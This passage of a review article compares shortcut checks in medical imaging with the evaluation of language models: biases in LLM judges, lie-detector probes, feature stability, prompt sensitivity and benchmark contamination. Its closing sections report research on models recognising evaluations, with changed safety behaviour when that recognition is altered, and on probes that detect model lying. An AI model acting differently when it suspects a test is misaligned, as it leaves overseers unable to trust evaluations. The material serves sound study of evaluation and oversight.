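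One of the judges, Qwen3.8-27B, changed about 9 percent of its verdicts on repeated everyday prompts. If a cue changed 12 percent of its verdicts, only the 3 points above that baseline would count as bias.

Position bias has almost disappeared from recent language-model judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed an excess of 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for the five from 2026. Length still matters, but its effect has reversed. Padding helped an answer with GPT-3.5 Turbo but hurt it with all five judges from 2026.

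The usual test can miss that reversal. Lukassen and colleagues based their study on the CALM benchmark, which pads only the worse answer. This makes a judge that penalizes padding look robust, or even more accurate, so they padded the better answer as well.

They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost far less to run. All eight had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 changed verdicts per 100. Telling the judge that most people preferred the worse answer changed an excess of 6 verdicts per 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it. Knowing a model's biases is therefore not enough to predict those of a cheaper judge built on it.

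In the most dramatic result, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. The drop may not be due to tone alone, because both answers in that test were meant to be correct and differed only in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite may also reduce.

Other recent studies disagree about length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on one benchmark. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias differs between model families, and that style bias ranges from 0.10 to 0.76. The size of the verbosity bias probably depends on the judge and on whether the extra length is useful detail or deliberate padding.

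### Lie detectors on unfamiliar data

Researchers also train probes on a language model's internal activations to detect whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. They can check these probes for shortcuts with leave-one-site-out testing, as in imaging, by treating each dataset as a site, training the probe on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out.

The results for probes resemble those from hospitals. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe on each of several question-answering datasets and found that most failed on other tasks, though some worked on closely related ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), each probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes trained on any of five kinds of factual truth worked on the other four. But a probe trained on "expectation-inverted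 lying" had an AUC of about 0.28 on those factual statements. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, true statements scored about 0.8 standard deviations lower than false ones on average.

As with the liver model that learned from empty crops, a score this far below chance suggests a rule that reversed. The probe may have learned to detect whether an answer matches what the prompt calls for, which is the true answer in ordinary questions but the false one in a setting that calls for lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this kind of confounding, in which the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same in the training data. No probe can learn from such data which of the two to detect, just as ComBat cannot separate the effects of site and disease when they coincide.

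Formatting can have the same effect as an acquisition protocol. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. One probe had been trained on factual statements without the markers that separate turns in a conversation, and it could perform poorly in chats. The researchers adapted a version to the chat format.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset. This is evidence that a shared direction for truth exists, but as with pooled cross-validation, it does not show that the probe would work on a new kind of data. Results on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers, give reason to doubt that it would. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that, of three probes tested on a part of the collection built from questions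 about hazardous knowledge, only the one trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies.

### Searching text for shortcuts

All of these tests start with a suspected cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, let a language model propose the suspects. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has three main steps:

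1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation.
2. A program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, a second model checks the rewrite, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

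Ten patterns survived the second step. BERT, a small language model from 2018, used nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Neither model used one pattern that multiplied the odds of a label by ten. The third step is therefore necessary, because a pattern can predict a label without the model using it, just as a model can encode a site without using it.

On a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, the search had no access to the annotators' identity labels but found six of the eight groups they had marked, missing "male" and "female". Using the patterns to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's last layer raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1 percent.

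The researchers also ran the first two steps on RewardBench 2. Length, lists and headings were among the patterns that predicted whether an answer was preferred or rejected. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time, though refusing may well be correct there. Without the third step, we can't tell which of these patterns a reward model uses.

The method can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss subtle differences in tone or topic. An edit may also change more than the pattern. In a manual check, 94 of 100 rewrites kept the correct label.

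### Splitting an X-ray embedding into features

Images rarely allow such simple patterns. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, instead searched the embedding of a chest X-ray network with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates each embedding $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, e_i$$

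Here $b$ is a constant, $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is its strength in this image, which is zero for most features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

The task was again to detect a collapsed lung, with the chest drain as the shortcut. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with the disease had a drain and nobody else did. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which up to 64 could be active at once. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses and had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe each one and score it from 0 to 10. When the model scored whether each feature marked a tube or line, 24 features received at least 8. When it scored whether each feature marked anything other than evidence of the disease, 38 received at least 8. This broader search found features for drains, heart monitor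 leads, printed text and image borders.

The researchers then used the selected features to find directions $v$ in the embedding along which the shortcut varies. They trained a linear classifier with weights $w$ and, in one version of the method, added the penalty $\lambda(w \cdot v)^2$, which discourages the classifier from using those directions but leaves information about the drain in the embedding. Accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of disease and drain was 33.3 percent with standard training and 56.0 percent with training data in which drain and disease were unrelated. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0 percent.

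That figure is still low for a yes-or-no question. Each of the four test groups had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's score by 4 percentage points, and small leads over balanced training mean little.

The search also depended indirectly on drain labels. The 600 images that supplied the directions had equal numbers of patients with and without a drain for each diagnosis, and the researchers chose their settings by accuracy in the worst group of a validation set. Both steps require drain labels, so a tester who had never thought of drains could not carry them out. The language model found the shortcut among the features without being told which images had a drain, which is probably the most useful part of the result. It is less clear whether the model would recognize a scanner's noise pattern, which has no obvious description.

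### Locating a shortcut in the image

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced OSCAR in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. The method requires users to name an attribute, such as the patient's sex, but not to know what the cue looks like. It compares three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. For each model, a standard attribution method estimates how much each part of an image influenced the output. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by influence and takes each region's median rank over all images. It then removes what the balanced model's ranking explains from the other two rankings and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that the tested model relies on the same regions as the sex classifier, beyond what the task requires.

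In the OSCAR study, networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs from 10,000 chest X-rays in which sex almost perfectly predicted the disease. OSCAR's correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, and they fell toward zero as the training data included more exceptions to the pattern. A probe on one of the networks predicted sex about equally well throughout, with an AUC of 0.92 at the most extreme imbalance and 0.91 with balanced data. OSCAR's correlations therefore reflected the change in the shortcut much more than the probe's AUC did.

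Knowing the regions did not always help fix the model. In photographs of faces, where networks used gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour, reducing the influence of the flagged regions raised one network's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 21 to 75 percent. For the chest X-rays, the same correction raised it from 26 to 30 percent in one network and lowered it slightly in another. The researchers suggest that the signs of sex in a chest X-ray are spread over much of the image, while the signs of the disease vary in position. The method also has no direct equivalent for text, because it requires images that line up with one another and sentences don't line up in this way.

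### Do the features recur?

A search based on a sparse autoencoder is only as reliable as the autoencoder's features. Training starts from random values, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary of features. Retraining with a new seed therefore tests whether the features are reproducible, as a repeat scan does in radiomics.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of features were shared between random seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the older model GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least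 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5 percent.

The two overlaps can't be compared directly because the models and dictionary sizes differ, and the matching rules may too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, counts a feature as shared only if the weights that detect it and the direction it adds to the embedding both match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions.

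The type of autoencoder also matters. These are some of the results for GPT-2, at similar numbers of active features:

| Type | Variance of the embeddings explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types that reproduced the embeddings most accurately had the least repeatable features. About 8 percent of TopK features were still unstable after training on ten times the usual amount of data. All runs used the same data in the same order, so the study measured repeatability only in the narrow sense. Different training text would probably lower the overlap further.

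Removing unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. But many of the unstable features respond to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. Such surface cues can serve as shortcuts in text, so a search that keeps only stable features may miss some shortcuts.

Unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same part of the embedding space in every run. A tester who finds a suspicious feature could therefore retrain the autoencoder several times and check whether a similar feature, or a combination of features covering the same directions, appears again.

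A plausible description of a feature cannot replace this check. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few features recurred, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

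## Testing whether a benchmark score measures the ability it names

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and people usually treat a model's score as a measure of knowledge. Like a radiomic feature, the score may reflect something else, such as the wording of the prompt, clues in the answer options, or questions the model saw in training. Testers can look for these influences with much the same checks that researchers use in imaging.

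### Rerunning the test

The simplest check is to run the same prompts again, because most language models generate text partly at random. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports, from 30 runs of each setup on six benchmarks, that some variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting in which a model always outputs the likeliest next word. A harder check is to reword the questions or change the template around them.

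Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, a model now long outdated. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models with typos, stray characters, paraphrases and other changes that preserve a question's meaning. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under the most damaging change to individual words, but only 0.4 under the most damaging paraphrase. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively.

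Romanou and colleagues also split the variance by source. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that a model answers correctly, the variance of its right and wrong answers is

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{differences between wordings}}.$$

Suppose a model always gets two of four questions right, always gets one wrong, and gets the last one right in half of its wordings. The variance between questions is 0.172 and the average variance between wordings of the same question is 0.063, so wording accounts for 27 percent of the total. In the study, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because the study ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of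 wording from chance. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes only 2.7 percent of the variance in MMLU scores to the prompt, while Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half to wording on the same benchmark. Romanou's share is for single answers, while Messing's is for the average over 200 questions, where answers that change from wrong to right cancel those that change from right to wrong. Messing's four templates, which gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent, were probably also milder changes than typos and stray quotation marks.

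A fifth template omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7 to 70 percent. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, similarly found that much apparent sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring that rejected correct answers in unexpected words. A tester who sees a large template effect should therefore first read some of the rejected answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports an effect that rigid scoring is less likely to explain: models gave differing answers to 15 to 30 percent of multiple-choice questions across the original wording and five paraphrases.

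The main source of variance also depends on the benchmark. On AILuminate, where language models judge whether responses are safe, Messing found that the choice of judge and its interactions with other factors accounted for 73 percent of the variance, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent. A small pilot that varies everything at once can show whether to spend the budget on more questions, templates or judges.

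Agreement between reruns can give false confidence, as it can with repeat scans on one machine. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes that reruns with one prompt all share that prompt's effect, so their agreement is not evidence about other prompts. It recommends a generalizability coefficient, a relative of the ICC that counts variation between prompts as error. A high ICC may also just mean that the models differ widely. *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, reports an ICC of 0.949 for eight models over 20 random draws of questions, but this does not show that the benchmark can distinguish two models of similar ability.

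### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 71 percent and model B 69 percent, each averaged over ten templates drawn independently, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across templates. The standard error of each average is 3/√10, or 0.95 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.95² + 0.95²), or 1.34 points. A's 2-point lead is 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

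Using the same ten templates for both models costs nothing extra and usually helps. A confusing template then tends to lower both scores, and part of its effect cancels in the difference. If the two models' scores have correlation $r$ across templates, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3^2 \times (1-r)}{10}}.$$

| Correlation across templates | Standard error of the difference | A's lead in standard errors |
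|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 3.3 |

Sclar and colleagues found that a format's effect on one model correlates only weakly with its effect on another, so the real gain may be closer to the second row than the last. The tester doesn't need to know the correlation, because the spread of the ten differences already reflects it.

If the claim is about questions of that kind in general, the choice of questions also adds uncertainty. On a benchmark with 200 questions, it can increase the standard error of each score by as much as about 3 points. Much of this also cancels when both models answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that after this pairing, randomness in the models' answers typically adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions, so averaging several runs per question is worthwhile.

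Published error bars often leave out some of these sources. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, the error bars reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated them to allow for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), they overlapped for all 16 pairs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also recommends explicit statistical models for this purpose.

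Developers can also inflate a score by trying several templates and reporting only the best result. With a standard deviation of 3 points across templates, the best of ten templates scores about 4.6 points above the mean on average, more than twice A's lead over B.

### Hiding part of the question

Removing the part of a question that a model should need is the benchmark counterpart of shuffling a tumour's voxels. This approach became prominent in 2018 with datasets for natural-language inference, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, cite work from that year by Poliak and colleagues, who gave models only the hypothesis, and by Gururangan and colleagues, who studied clues left by the people who wrote the examples. A model that beats chance without the premise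 must be using such clues.

For multiple-choice benchmarks, the tester gives the model the answer options without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer this way and tested it on held-out items. The last column applies the same correction for chance as the site probes:

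| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Guessing | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% | 0.19 |

Two of these benchmarks were meant to improve on older ones. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, on which the same method scored only 87 percent. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten. A language model wrote the additional wrong options, which seem to be easier to tell from the right answer.

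Like a site probe, the trained classifier measures which clues are available, but a model may not use those clues when it is also given the question. Qwen3-4B scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone with the training and 23 percent without it.

A model can also answer correctly without seeing the question by working out what it probably was. Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models only the options, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent right on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then read the written reasoning of three models. Some of it relied on shallow clues, such as choosing a car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the right answer to a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer. But the models also often tried to infer the missing question. Their guess matched the real question 83 percent of the time when they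 answered correctly, compared with 9 percent when they answered wrongly.

In Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, questions that models could reconstruct like this no longer counted as having a shortcut.

On the original TruthfulQA, this lowered the share of flagged questions from 83 to 6 percent. Removing the flagged questions from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models. But the exclusion may be too generous, because the same study found 47 percent of the TruthfulQA questions online, so a model may have recalled a question from training instead of working it out.

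*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested for such recall by asking 12 models to reconstruct 2,576 medical exam questions from their answer options. The best model reconstructed 26.8 percent of the questions and the weakest 9.3 percent. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. Even for the best model, a gap of that size raises the overall score by only about 2 points. This estimate is rough because a model may have seen questions it can't reconstruct, and easy questions may be easier to reconstruct.

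They also ran the opposite control, giving the models the question without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Not all of this drop comes from losing the chance to guess, since producing an answer is harder than recognizing one, and a question such as "which of the following is true?" makes no sense without its options. But a doctor who asks about a patient usually has no list of options, so the lower score may better reflect accuracy in real use.

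### Questions from new sources

A tester can imitate a left-out hospital by scoring a model on questions whose authors contributed nothing to its training data. This requires a record of who wrote what, so testers more often use questions published after the model's training cut-off, the date of its latest training data. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a collection of medical cases, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cut-off than on the full set, by at most about 4 points. Memorization or outdated medical knowledge could explain the drops.

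New questions may also simply be harder, as patients at a new hospital may be. *AlgoBench* (2026) offers a way to check, because it pairs programming problems with altered versions. These are the results for GPT-4o, an older model:

| Year of the problem | Original | Altered version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% | 38.2 |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% | 23.1 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 18.6 points from the older problems to the 2024 ones on the original versions, but by only 3.5 points on the altered versions. This suggests that GPT-4o had memorized many of the older problems, because if the 2024 problems were much harder, the altered versions should show a similar drop.

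Recent models have this problem too. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 percent of 89 programming tasks but 62.5 percent after changes to the requirements or starting code, though the changes may have made some tasks harder. On a music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed four vocal ranges that appeared in the hidden scoring test but not in the instructions, which is more direct evidence. The study found possible recall on 9 of 63 tasks for that model and on 1 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

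*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a recent publication date does not guarantee an uncontaminated test, since a new question can repeat old material. It also cites evidence that inflated scores don't always change how models rank. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly while overstating what all of them can do.

### Adjusting rankings for length and style

Some benchmarks have people or language models choose the better of two answers. These choices can favour long or heavily formatted answers, so developers adjust the rankings, much as ComBat adjusts features for the scanner. An early example, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), estimated how often a model would win if answer length had no effect. The adjusted scores correlated at 0.98 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. This is limited support for the adjustment,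 because those votes can also favour length. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) extended the adjustment to other aspects of style and found that length had the most influence.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this method to 137,113 votes on Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. The model behind the ranking is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

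where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in a style feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's association with winning. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19 percent higher odds of winning. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its votes against model B (odds of 1.5), and its answers contain that much more bold text. Dividing 1.5 by 1.19 gives adjusted odds of 1.26, or a win rate of 56 percent. The adjustment removes those 4 points whether the bold text only attracted voters' attention or made a complicated answer clearer. ComBat can remove real differences between patients in the same way.

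Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. With the live website's own adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted rankings did not agree better with tests of ability, so GPT-5.3's rise may not be a correction. For 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The difference between 0.717 and 0.703 could easily be chance.

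Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. They also suggest an experiment to find out how much of the formatting effect is bias, by changing the presentation while keeping the content fixed, as researchers do when testing reward models.

### When a model recognizes the test

A language model may behave differently if it recognizes an evaluation, whereas a tumour looks the same whether or not its scan is part of a study. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognize evaluations. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where a transcript came from. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each company's family, the newest model tested did best.

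Some of this may come from how the researchers put the collection together. Chats made up 76 percent of the evaluation transcripts but only 56 percent of those from ordinary use, which included more transcripts from agents working with tools. Classifying transcripts only by whether they were chats would give an AUC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues found another confounder, the model that wrote the transcript, which explained 11 percent of the variance in scores for ordinary use. Every model they tested rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use. They corrected for this confounder with a mild version of ComBat.

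These results show what models can recognize when asked, but not whether they act on it. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or removed the directions inside a model that represent being tested, and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. This is better evidence than a probe provides, though removing a direction can also damage other abilities, as it did with brain scans. How often models change their behaviour without such intervention is still unknown.

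Developers can at least count how often a model's output mentions that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety evaluations and real traffic and finds the two similar, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. A low rate is only weak evidence that a model doesn't recognize tests, because it can recognize one without mentioning it. A high rate can make an evaluation unusable, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

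A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines an evaluation less if the task itself causes it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, runs tasks from real use in the same simulated environment as its evaluations. If the model suspects a test on those tasks too, the environment is probably the cause, and the evaluators can make it more realistic. If only the evaluation tasks arouse suspicion, and real users send similar tasks, the model would be just as suspicious in real use, so its behaviour in the evaluation is still informative.

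### How far the comparison with imaging goes

Benchmarks have no equivalent of a phantom. An answer key gives the right answer to each question, but nobody has a model with a known amount of medical reasoning to calibrate a test against. Researchers can deliberately train a model on test questions to see whether a check detects the leak, but this only calibrates the check.

Results also go out of date faster than in imaging, because companies replace their models every few months and sometimes update them without notice, whereas the formula for contrast hasn't changed in ten years. For this reason, Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the model version and time of every request. Biases can also change, as AI judges' preference for longer answers did, so a correction estimated on one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

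| Imaging check | Benchmark counterpart | What it detects | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat scan | New runs, paraphrases and templates | Scores that depend on chance or wording | Outputs can be random even when the input is identical |
| Phantom | None | | No model has a known amount of the ability |
| Shuffled voxels | Options without the question, hypothesis without the premise | Clues that make the question unnecessary | A capable model may work out or remember what is missing |
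| Site probe | Asking or probing whether a text comes from a test | Recognition of evaluations | The list of possible cues is open-ended, and the model may change its behaviour |
| Left-out hospital | New authors, or questions from after the cut-off | Memorized questions and habits of particular authors | Training data are rarely public, and the model may be replaced before enough new questions exist |
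| ComBat | Rankings adjusted for length and style | Rankings that depend on presentation | Style can be part of the quality of an answer, while a scanner is never part of a tumour |
| Editing one part of an image | Rewriting one property of a question or answer | Whether the score depends on that property | A rewrite can change the meaning as well |
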